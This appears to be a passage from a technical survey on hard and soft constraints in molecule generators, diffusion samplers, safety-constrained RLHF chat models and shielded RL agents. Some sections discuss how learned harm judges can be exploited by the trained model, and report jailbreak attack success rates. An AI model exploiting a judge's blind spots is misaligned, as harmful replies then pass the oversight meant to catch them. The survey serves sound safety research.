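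discarding: q(m) = (1/v) Σ p(s) over the valid strings s with D(s) = m

repairing: q(m) = Σ p(s) over all strings s with D(s) = m

Discarding malformed strings preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two molecules, but masking does not. Repairing a malformed string adds its probability to that of the molecule the decoder turns it into.

To test this, Skinnider took strings that the SELFIES models had generated and decoded them again under looser rules. Allowing carbon five bonds, then discarding the molecules that broke the real rules, brought the output closer to the training data. Removing the bond limits brought it closer still. Since the strings were the same, the difference must come from how the decoder treated the errors.

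Molecules from SELFIES models had too few aromatic rings (flat, stable rings such as benzene) and too many other rings. The repairs contributed to this bias, since the repaired strings showed the same pattern. The bias also limited the range of molecules the models generated. After training on 100,000 molecules from the GDB-13 database, each model generated 100 million strings. The SMILES models covered significantly more of the database, even though fewer of their strings were valid.

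Discarding invalid strings after generation is still a hard constraint, because no invalid molecule gets through. The experiment favours enforcing the rule this way instead of inside the notation, at least when most outputs are valid and checking is fast. Here, 90.2% of strings were valid, so one valid molecule takes 1.11 attempts on average, and checking a million strings took 7.5 minutes on a single processor.

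The title slightly overstates the experiment's result. SELFIES models generally did worse than SMILES models even without bond limits, so something other than those limits causes part of the gap.

### Later tests of SELFIES

That other cause may be how each notation writes aromatic rings. SMILES marks an aromatic atom with a lower-case letter, whereas SELFIES spells out alternating single and double bonds, which a model can easily get wrong. *PROFIS*, a 2025 system for designing molecules against a chosen biological target, produced badly assembled aromatic systems with SELFIES that did not appear with SMILES. It also produced strained rings, oversized rings and long carbon tails, though all of these molecules were valid.

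*Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* also found that SELFIES moved the output further from the training data. It suggests that the notation is harder to learn because the same symbol can mean an atom in one place and a number in another, or nothing if the decoder ignores it. General-purpose language models seem to have similar trouble. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) found that they did worse with SELFIES than with SMILES when given only a few examples. It proposes letting the model write SMILES and converting only the invalid strings to SELFIES. This guarantees validity but brings back the repairs that Skinnider warned about.

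SMILES and SELFIES differ most on tasks that specify part of the structure. In *BioMatrix*, the four-billion-parameter model generated molecules containing the requested chemical groups 27.1% of the time with SMILES and 0.5% with SELFIES. The SMILES version predicted the exact product of a reaction in 77.9% of cases, and the SELFIES version in 69.1%. *BioMatrix* concludes that neither notation dominates, since SELFIES still gives higher validity. But a filter can remove invalid SMILES outputs, while it can't make up for SELFIES' weaker performance on these tasks, so SMILES with a filter looks like the better choice for most generation tasks.

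SELFIES still has an advantage in methods that edit strings directly. *Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* notes that any mismatch between paired SMILES symbols makes the whole string invalid, a serious obstacle for an algorithm that improves a molecule by small random changes. Skinnider also accepts that validity may matter more in some kinds of design search.

Any notation also leaves out some structures. *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (2025) lists several that SELFIES cannot express directly, including bonds whose electrons spread over several atoms outside an aromatic ring. A filter's accuracy also depends on its parser. Skinnider counted a string as valid if RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, could read it. Blopig's *Out of the box RDKit-valid is an imperfect metric* (2024) warns that many rejections may result from how the model wrote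 certain nitrogen atoms in rings, rather than from impossible atoms such as carbon with five bonds. Some of the discarded strings probably represent real molecules but contain a small notation error.

### Diffusion models and the distribution they should sample

Robot movements and images usually come from a different kind of generator, the diffusion model. During training, developers add random noise to real examples, and a network called the denoiser learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. To generate a new example, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, typically over tens to hundreds of steps. The early steps set the coarse structure, and later steps add detail. Each step updates the whole object at once. For example, a robot's path of sixteen waypoints is a single point in a space with two or three dimensions per waypoint, and the sampler moves that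 point.

If C is the allowed set and the model lands in it with probability ρ, the ideal constrained generator would draw from the model's own distribution cut down to C:

p(x | C) = p(x) / ρ if x is in C, and 0 otherwise

Rejection sampling confines generated molecules and trajectories exactly to the allowed region, as it does for text. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) explain in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* that it takes about 1/ρ complete runs per accepted sample, where ρ is the probability that a run lands in the region.

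There is also an exact correction within a single run, and it is the continuous counterpart of the weighting by Φ that corrects a grammar mask. Let Φ_t(x) be the probability that a noisy sample x at noise level t will end up in C if the model continues freely. The sampler normally follows the gradient of log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of noisy samples at that level. To sample the constrained distribution, it should follow

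∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log Φ_t(x)

Φ usually cannot be computed, so it has to be learned. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) trains a small network to predict it from finished examples labelled only as passing or failing. On small molecules, the method raised the share that passed a filter for drug-like properties from 54.3% to 96.8%. This is a soft constraint, because 3.2% still failed. At a starting rate of 54.3%, simple rejection needs fewer than two attempts on average per accepted molecule, so the method is more useful for rare conditions. Where only 1.7% of images qualified, it needed less than one-fiftieth of the computation that rejection did per accepted image. A final check would make the constraint hard with little extra computation.

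### Projection at each step

Projection is a more direct way to reach the allowed set. After each denoising step, the sampler replaces the current point with the nearest point in C:

Π(x) = the y in C that minimises ‖y − x‖

If the last operation is an exact projection onto the allowed region C, the result lies in C. But the rule describes finished samples, and a half-finished sample is mostly noise, so the allowed point nearest to it need not resemble anything in the training data.

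Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, show how repeated projection can go wrong on a toy problem. The training points fill a ring, and a constraint added later allows only a small region. Projection gave points that satisfied the constraint, but 31 of 64 lay far outside the ring. Noise at an early step had carried these samples towards a part of the allowed region with no training data, and the repeated projections kept them there. Jung and colleagues' sampler completes many candidate samples at each step and steers towards those that comply. It put 60 of 64 points inside both the ring and the allowed region, though it doesn't guarantee that points will land there.

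An obvious improvement is to project the denoiser's estimate of the finished sample instead of the noisy one, since the rule describes finished samples. But the projected estimate can still be unlike the data, because the projection makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If a rule fixes the values of a smooth curve at three points, the nearest compliant curve may be the old one with three sudden jumps.

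*Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) avoids the jumps by adjusting the noisy sample until the denoiser's estimate satisfies the rule. Because the finished curve always comes out of the denoiser, a change at one point spreads realistically to its neighbours. The sampler then adds fresh noise to the estimate to return it to the proper noise level, and repeats the adjustment several times before moving on.

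They compared the methods on three problems. On a global weather model, their method came closer to satisfying the constraint than the others and followed the true weather for longer. The table covers the other two problems. One uses two-dimensional data, with 24 combinations of data and constraint. The other uses trajectories of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system, and each generated trajectory has to agree with measurements of a true one at three moments. Output with exactly the right distribution would have a match score of 0.5 in the table, and the error is the distance from the true trajectory.

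| Method | What it projects | 2D: allowed | 2D: match | Chaotic system: allowed | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected diffusion | Noisy sample | 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.8% | 1.137 | 296 s |
| Constrained posterior sampling | Estimate of finished sample | 31.6% | 0.373 | 0.0% | 1.179 | 51 s |
| Predict-Project-Renoise | Noisy sample, judged by the estimate | 79.0% | 0.375 | 82.7% | 0.503 | 80 s |

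The simpler methods' low rates are for rules that are hard to satisfy, curved equations with very tight tolerances. No formula gives the nearest point that satisfies these rules, so every method has to approximate it by repeated small adjustments. On a simple rule such as a maximum speed, projection is exact. Still, the table shows that a method that guarantees compliance in theory can fail nearly every time when its projection step is only approximate.

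Predict-Project-Renoise has no guarantee either, and about a fifth of its samples failed. If users discard the failures, it takes about one-twelfth as much time per allowed sample on the chaotic system as the next most compliant method. On the two-dimensional problem, however, HDC, which projects the estimate and adds noise again, took less time per allowed sample. HDC complied only 30.3% of the time, but it ran in 3.5 seconds, compared with 14.9 for Predict-Project-Renoise, and had the same match score.

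### Barriers that tighten during sampling

Projection enforces the full rule from the start, when the sample is still noise. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) instead starts with a loose rule and tightens it as the sample takes shape.

The designer writes the rule as a smooth function h, called a barrier function, that is zero or positive exactly where a sample is allowed:

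C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

The starting noise x_T will almost certainly break the rule, so the method adds an allowance ε(t):

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

The allowance starts large enough to make h̃ non-negative, never grows, and reaches zero when sampling ends. If the starting noise has h = −16 and the allowance shrinks from 16 at a constant rate, h may be as low as −8 halfway through and −0.16 with one hundredth of the schedule left. The samples that satisfy h̃ ≥ 0 at each moment form a tube that narrows to C.

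At step k the sampler has a noisy sample x_k, and it counts down to the finished sample x_0. It adds a correction u_k to the model's own movement so that

h̃(x_{k−1}, t_{k−1}) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h̃(x_k, t_k)

Here Δt is the step size and α is a positive constant with αΔt ≤ 1. By the theorem, if this condition holds at every step, the finished sample is in C. This is because h̃ starts at zero or above, and each new value is at least the old one times a nonnegative factor, so h̃ never falls below zero. The allowance is zero at the end, so h(x_0) ≥ 0. The argument works for an allowed set of any shape and for every possible draw of the noise, because the sampler computes the correction after drawing the noise.

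The sampler takes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. Gadginmath and colleagues also bound how far the corrections move the output from the model's own distribution. Each correction u adds ‖u‖²/g² to the bound, where g is the noise level, so a correction of a given size adds less when the noise is high. This bound is less well supported than the safety theorem, because its proof treats each correction as a fixed shift of random noise, whereas the algorithm chooses the correction after seeing the noise.

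The software enforces the theorem's condition only approximately. Solving the condition exactly for u is usually impossible, so the sampler uses a linear approximation of h̃ around the current sample. Gadginmath and colleagues give no bound on the accumulated error. In one image test with a final tolerance of 0.005, the largest error in a single step ranged from 5.81 to 22.69, depending on how the tube narrowed. Later steps can correct an early error, but an error in the last step remains. The remedy is to compute h once on the finished sample and reject the sample if h is negative.

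In the experiments, no finished sample broke its rule. In one test, a robot arm pushed a block to a target. Over 100 episodes, the original model broke a smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode, while the corrected model never broke it. Both had a task score of 0.92. The corrected model took 63 milliseconds per plan, 34% longer than the original's 47. In the image tests, the overhead was about 13%, and the unconstrained part of the picture kept about 90% of its diversity.

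A comparison of the barrier method with projection required the bottom third of a bedroom picture to be dark. Projection produced something like a strip of black tape across the picture, while the barrier method produced a room with dark furniture. This is a single example, and neither Gadginmath and colleagues nor Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe tested the other's method. Barriers suit limits such as "no more than", while Predict-Project-Renoise is built for exact equations, so the two methods also solve somewhat different problems.

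All corrections during sampling work better in many small steps than in a few large ones. In *Integration Matters*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) show a model of bouncing balls that avoided collisions by jittering when the correction method didn't use projection. As a soft constraint, they propose training the model on its own sampling runs so that it needs less correction. With the barrier method, cutting the steps from 200 to 50 left the constrained part of an image intact but made the rest visibly worse.

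### Allowed and still unsafe

The barrier theorem guarantees that h(x) ≥ 0, but whether that makes a sample safe depends on who wrote h and how well. Gadginmath and colleagues tried to keep inappropriate content out of images by using learned classifiers as the barrier. This failed several times because the classifier gave an unsafe image a high safety score, so the condition already held and the sampler made no correction. In this report's terms, a judge had replaced the specification, so the theorem still held but guaranteed only that the classifier's score was high enough.

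A hand-written formula can have a gap as well. The robot's smoothness limit is meant to prevent jerks that damage motors, but it applies to the average squared bend over a plan:

(1/15) Σ ‖a_{s+1} − 2a_s + a_{s−1}‖² ≤ 1.5

Here a_s is the s-th waypoint. The limit on the average bend allows a total of 22.5, and a plan that is straight everywhere else may put all of it into one sharp turn. That turn could break a motor even though the method strictly enforces the limit. A separate limit for each bend would fit the purpose better, and the method could enforce it, as it already does for separate pixels in images.

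Constraining a plan also doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within the constraints when it carries out the plan. Gadginmath and colleagues note that avoiding collisions would require a model of how commands move the arm. Jung and colleagues compared their sampler with earlier constrained planners on a robot arm, using obstacles that were absent from training. In the most cluttered scene, their sampler reached the goal safely in 75% of trials. SafeDiffuser, an older barrier method that ignores the arm's dynamics, did so in 1%. A projection method with an approximate model of the dynamics never reached the goal safely, because the safety margins it needed closed off the narrow gaps. In the easiest scene, the projection method did better than the sampler, succeeding in 87% of trials compared with 77%.

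Firm safety comes from a separate gate, which replaces a dangerous action with a backup manoeuvre. The sampler is meant to propose plans that the gate will seldom need to change. In a maze with thickened walls, the gate intervened on 24% of time steps when the planner took account of it and 52% when it did not. Neither version hit a wall, but taking account of the gate raised safe arrivals from 90% to 94%. The gain in safe arrivals was larger when the backup could accelerate only in certain directions, from 62% to 76% in one case and from 60% to 88% in another.

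The gap is wider for molecules, because the specification covers bonds while the concern is what a substance does in the body. Poisons satisfy the same bonding rules as medicines, so a generator that produces only valid molecules can still produce toxic ones. Property filters narrow the region with rules of thumb about size and solubility, which help predict whether the body will absorb a drug but not whether the drug will do harm. A learned toxicity predictor can rank candidates, but as a boundary it would have the same weakness as the image classifiers. It is also likely to be least reliable on molecules unlike those in its training data, which are often the ones a designer wants. Designers still need laboratory tests to determine which candidates are safe.

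## A chat model trained under a limit on average harm

A chat model that takes questions from anyone could write replies that help people hurt themselves or others. No formal grammar separates those replies from the rest, and nobody has a formula for how harmful a paragraph is, so developers can collect people's judgments of harm and train a second model to imitate those judgments. They can then train the chat model to keep the average harm score its replies get from the second model under a limit.

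The mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds costs and budgets to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary one. The goal is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. For a chat model, developers usually treat a whole reply as one action, so the sums over time disappear:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

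Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, R scores helpfulness, C scores harm and d is the limit. The averages run over the training prompts and the replies the model might write to them.

### Separate scores for help and harm

The first to train a language model this way were Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train chat models. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chat model then learns to write replies that score well. The predicted probability that people prefer reply y₁ to reply y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

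P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₂) − R(y₁)))

A single preference between two replies combines judgments of helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harm, following a procedure from the dataset *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators also labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when giving one overall preference.

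The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost model's scale, so harmful replies score above zero and harmless ones below.

### The multiplier as a price on harm

The Lagrangian method replaces the constraint with a price λ, called the multiplier, on each unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

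1. The chat model writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward and cost models score each reply.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the chat model to increase the average of R − λC.
4. It then adjusts the price by λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)), where C̄ is the recent average cost and η is a small step size.

The multiplier rises while the average harm score exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. A further penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the language natural and discourages the chat model from exploiting errors in the two scores.

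Suppose the limit on average cost is zero and the model can answer every prompt either frankly, with reward 3 and cost 2, or cautiously, with reward 1 and cost −2. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the frank reply scores 3 − 2λ and the cautious one 1 + 2λ, so the frank reply scores higher when λ is below 0.5 and the cautious one scores higher when λ is above 0.5. The best policy within the limit gives each reply half the time. Its average reward is 2 and its average cost is zero, so it meets the limit even though half its replies are harmful.

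Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even the moderate weights gave worse results than the multiplier.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful replies, and added those prompts to the training set. The share of replies that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose, so the drop did not come merely from the model refusing everything.

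### What an average permits

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every possible reply. They replaced it with a soft constraint on the average because guaranteeing the safety of all possible replies is hard with reinforcement learning.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". If one reply has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. They also started with a model whose average score was already under the limit, though nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training it with the average limit made it no safer because it already met the limit.

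Their remedy, RePO, penalises the average of max(C, 0), which counts only the harmful side of each score, so an extremely safe reply cannot offset an unsafe one. The table shows the results for two small models with the cost limit set to zero. GPT-4 and the cost model judged replies to largely different sets of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
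|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF brought average harm well below the limit for both models, but the cost model still rated about 9% of one model's replies and 23% of the other's as unsafe. RePO does better on both measures, but it is still a penalty method and leaves some unsafe replies.

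Average harm also depends on which prompts people send. Suppose a harmful reply scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the limit on the average is 0.05. A model that responds harmfully to 5% of prompts meets the limit exactly. If the prompts that draw harmful replies grow to 20% of traffic, average harm rises to 0.20, four times the limit, even though the model hasn't changed.

In general, if prompts come in groups with shares w_k and the model's harm rate on group k is h_k, the average is

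E[C] = Σ_k w_k h_k

Training determines the harm rates, but users determine the shares. A user who sends only prompts from the bad group gets a harmful reply every time. With a hard constraint every h_k is zero, so no mix of prompts can cause a violation. (The same weakness appears outside chat, as in the insulin-dosing policies discussed later, which met new patients.)

### Stronger limits during training

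One response is to make more certain that the average really is under the limit. HC-RLHF, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a margin for variance during training:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit, and K grows with the confidence required and shrinks with the number of samples. After training, the method tests the model on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if a statistical upper bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". The probability that the method returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

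With δ set to 0.1, the method produced no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence for the guarantee. In single runs at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

However, a 90% chance that average harm is low does not mean that a given reply has a 90% chance of being safe. The guarantee also assumes that prompts in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common in use, as happens in the 5% example.

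The limit is also less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels. Rankings constrain only the difference in cost between two replies to the same prompt, so the model would fit them equally well if 10 were added to every cost. A cost of zero therefore doesn't necessarily mark the boundary between harmless and harmful replies.

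CS-RLHF, from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit:

maximise E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0)

If λ is large enough, no gain in reward can outweigh a large violation. The theorem bounds the excess by ε when λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 10, the theorem requires a λ of at least 1,000 to keep the excess within 0.01. The experiments use a moderate λ and do not calculate R_max, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

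Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, Pandit and colleagues state that their objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)". They avoid a per-reply limit because, they say, it would have to hold for the worst reply the model could write, and training against a single worst case is brittle. Training alone cannot make a harmful reply impossible anyway, because every token keeps some probability.

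RePO and CS-RLHF look similar, but RePO applies the maximum to each reply before averaging, while CS-RLHF applies it to the average. For two replies with costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, CS-RLHF gives no penalty because the average is negative, while RePO gives a penalty of 2.5. CS-RLHF reduces this problem by using costs between 0 and 1, so a very safe reply can offset little of a harmful reply's cost. But a limit of 0.05 would still allow one reply in twenty to have a cost of 1 if the others had a cost of 0.

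Two methods from 2026 address rare, severe failures. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAD, which compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model has a lower cost at every quantile, so that, for example, its worst 1% of replies are better than the reference's worst 1%. The training formula does not require this, because it adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse. A large improvement in ordinary replies could therefore satisfy the formula even if the worst replies got worse. Giving the highest-cost quantiles more weight reduces this risk.

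The other method concerns what happens when a developer trains a safe model further on a new task, which can undo its safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on average damage does not control how often serious damage occurs. For example, an average of 1 allows 5% of examples to suffer damage of 20 if the rest suffer none. They instead limit the share of safety examples on which the model becomes too much less likely to give the approved reply:

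share of examples with damage above τ ≤ α

They set α to 5%. At each training step, the method changes the update only as much as needed to keep this condition satisfied, using the barrier mathematics described for robot movements in the previous section. It needs no cost model because it measures the probability of replies that people have already approved. But the condition covers only the examples in the safety dataset, and noise can still cause violations because each step uses a small sample of them.

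### Limits applied while the model writes

Other methods leave the trained model alone and intervene in each reply. In May 2025, Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, proposed SaP, which draws a boundary in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. From examples labelled safe or unsafe, SaP learns a set of flat boundaries called facets:

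φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every facet k

Here f is a vector of features computed from the internal state, and φ_k and ξ_k set the direction and position of facet k. If the state is outside the region before a token is generated, the method looks for the nearest state inside it and continues from there. The facets were not assigned specific things to detect, but some specialised, with one reacting mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying.

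Chen and colleagues tested SaP on nine kinds of attack designed to draw out harmful replies. For each model, they trained SaP on examples from the three most effective attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Ministral-8B responded to many attacks with incoherent text, which defeats the attacker but is not a useful refusal. The method has no formal guarantee. The facets classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly, and the search for a state inside them is approximate.

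InferenceGuard comes closest to a limit on every reply. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each reply its own harm budget and track what remains after each token:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ, with z_0 = d

Here c_t is the cost of the latest token and γ is the discount factor. Costs are never negative, so once a reply has used up its budget, later tokens cannot restore it, and safety compensation within a reply is impossible. The software samples several continuations, discards those that exceed the budget or that a small trained network predicts will do so, and continues from the best of the rest.

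According to the theorem, if running out of budget carries an infinite cost and some policy still achieves a finite total cost, the optimal policy stays within budget with probability one. The software lacks this guarantee because it replaces infinity with a large number and searches a limited set of continuations. It kept 91.04% of replies within budget on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the search finds no reply within budget would make the budget a hard constraint on the cost model's score. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work.

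*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a method that also keeps the model frozen and balances reward against harm as the model generates its response.

### The cost model can be wrong

Most of these methods limit a learned score, so a harmful reply does not count against the limit if the cost model rates it as harmless. In this report's terms, the cost model is a judge. The judges in Safe RLHF correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test replies as safe or unsafe, and identified the more harmful of two replies about three times in four. They scored one reply at a time, so they could miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

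Training teaches the chat model to produce replies that get a low harm score, including harmful replies that the judge wrongly passes. The image classifiers in the previous section failed in a similar way, by giving unsafe images a high safety score.

Pandit and colleagues identify a structural flaw in judges that learn mainly from rankings. Five replies to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Even if all five replies are harmless, the comparisons still push some scores above others, which can move a harmless reply past the threshold for "unsafe". They also found that the Safe RLHF judge reacted to alarming words. For example, it marked a reply to a novelist as unsafe even though the reply suggested calling a locksmith instead of explaining how to pick a lock.

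Their own judge learns only from safe and unsafe labels. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound alarming. On two models' replies to these prompts, their judge scored 0.91 and 0.96, human reviewers scored 0.89 and 0.92, and the Safe RLHF judge scored 0.07 and 0.32.

The weakness is probably real, but those last figures may exaggerate it. In another test by Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF judge rated only 9.4% of 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF model as safe. When Peng and colleagues used a published Safe RLHF judge on other prompts, the share rated safe was 90.58%. Different prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the two teams may have applied the judge or its threshold differently.

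The new judge makes mistakes too. It passed 898 of 1,000 replies from the CS-RLHF model, and human experts found 56 of those unsafe. On 120 unseen attack prompts, it rated 106 of that model's replies safe, compared with 22 from the Safe RLHF model. But the CS-RLHF model was trained with this judge, so the comparison favours it. When people compared replies to 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF's advantage was much smaller, with a harmlessness win rate of 59%.

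### Why train this way at all

Constrained training can reduce harms that nobody knows how to define with a rule. Chen and colleagues note that safety constraints on language are hard to specify by hand because they are complex and depend on context. For example, the same sentence about poison could appear in a detective story, a first-aid guide or a plan to kill someone. People can often tell these cases apart, though they also disagree fairly frequently, and a model trained on their judgments can learn much of the distinction.

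The reduction from 53.08% to 2.45% is large, and no rule-based filter in the previous sections could have achieved it. A low rate of mildly harmful replies may be acceptable for a service that mostly answers ordinary questions. But a low average is not enough for instructions that could kill many people, because a single reply can cause the harm and people who want the instructions will keep asking.

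Dai and colleagues recommend combining training with checks before and after the model writes. A developer can put an exact rule in a gate, such as a ban on sending out any customer's card number, and leave insults, threats and bad medical advice to training and a judge. The gate still works if the mix of prompts changes, but the developer has to keep measuring those other harms on the prompts users send.

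## Game-playing agents behind a shield

Shields use a model of the environment to block actions that lead to a violation later. Researchers have tested them mainly in games, because a programmer can usually define losing a game exactly and can often write down how each move changes the game. Nobody can define the harms of a chat reply that exactly, or write down how a reply leads to them. A shield can work while the agent is still learning by trial and error, when it makes most of its mistakes.

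Suppose an agent in a maze game like Pac-Man collects coins while a ghost chases it, and the rule is that the ghost must never catch the agent. A check that looks only one step ahead would let the agent walk into a dead end with the ghost behind it. A shield blocks the turn into the dead end.

### From a rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took shields that engineers had developed for conventional control software and applied them to learning agents. Its main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

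The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The maze rule is simply G(not caught). Two of the tank's rules are:

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The second formula means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed for the two seconds after that.

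Software then translates the formulas into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time. It enters an error state as soon as the events so far form a bad prefix, a sequence that breaks the rule however it continues. The tank's rules are all safety properties, so the automaton misses no violation. For the valve rule, it has to track only the valve's position and how recently that position changed.

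The shield also needs a model of the tank. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1. The model needs no probabilities and leaves out energy use, which the agent learns about for itself.

Combining the automaton with the model gives a two-player game, which has 602 states for the tank. The agent chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses any flows the model allows. The agent loses if the automaton enters its error state.

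Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game by working backwards. The algorithm first marks the losing states as dangerous. It then adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads to a dangerous state. It repeats this until it finds no more. The states left over form the winning region W, and the shield permits an action only if the agent is sure to stay in that region:

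permitted(s) = { a : every next state the model allows after a is in W }

The shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody is using hot water. A one-step check would permit opening it at 97 litres, because the level a second later is at most 99. But the agent would then have to either overflow the tank or close the valve too soon.

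Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rules in every environment that fits the model, and that it blocks an action only if one of those environments could then force a violation. This makes it as permissive as a sound shield can be, but it can still block actions that would not have led to a violation. For example, it blocks opening the valve at 95 litres even while someone is running a bath that would have used the extra water.

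The proof doesn't cover events the model rules out. The construction counts them as a win for the agent, so that the shield doesn't have to handle them. If the inlet delivered 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

### Learning with a shield in place

Designers can install a shield as a mask or as a gate that replaces forbidden actions. The gate works with any agent, including one that has finished training. But an agent trained behind a gate may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, because the gate replaces each one with something harmless. If the agent gets the reward for the replacement, its best policy can include choosing forbidden actions. The gate then has to stay in place after training.

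In Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. In a simple driving game, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never hit one.

They also tried Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing early without any divers. The agent never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without a shield. Other objects in the water could still destroy the submarine, because neither rule covered them.

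### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the agent in the maze must take one of two routes past the ghost. The ghost catches it with probability 0.01 on the cautious route and 0.2 on the fast one, which has more coins. The shields described so far treat any chance of capture as unacceptable, so they would block both routes. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical answer in such cases is to lower the safety requirement.

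The designer might accept a 5% chance of capture over the whole game. One way to use this figure is as a limit on each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then plays as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is within the limit. If no action is within the limit, it permits only the least risky one. In the maze, it would permit the cautious route and always block the fast one.

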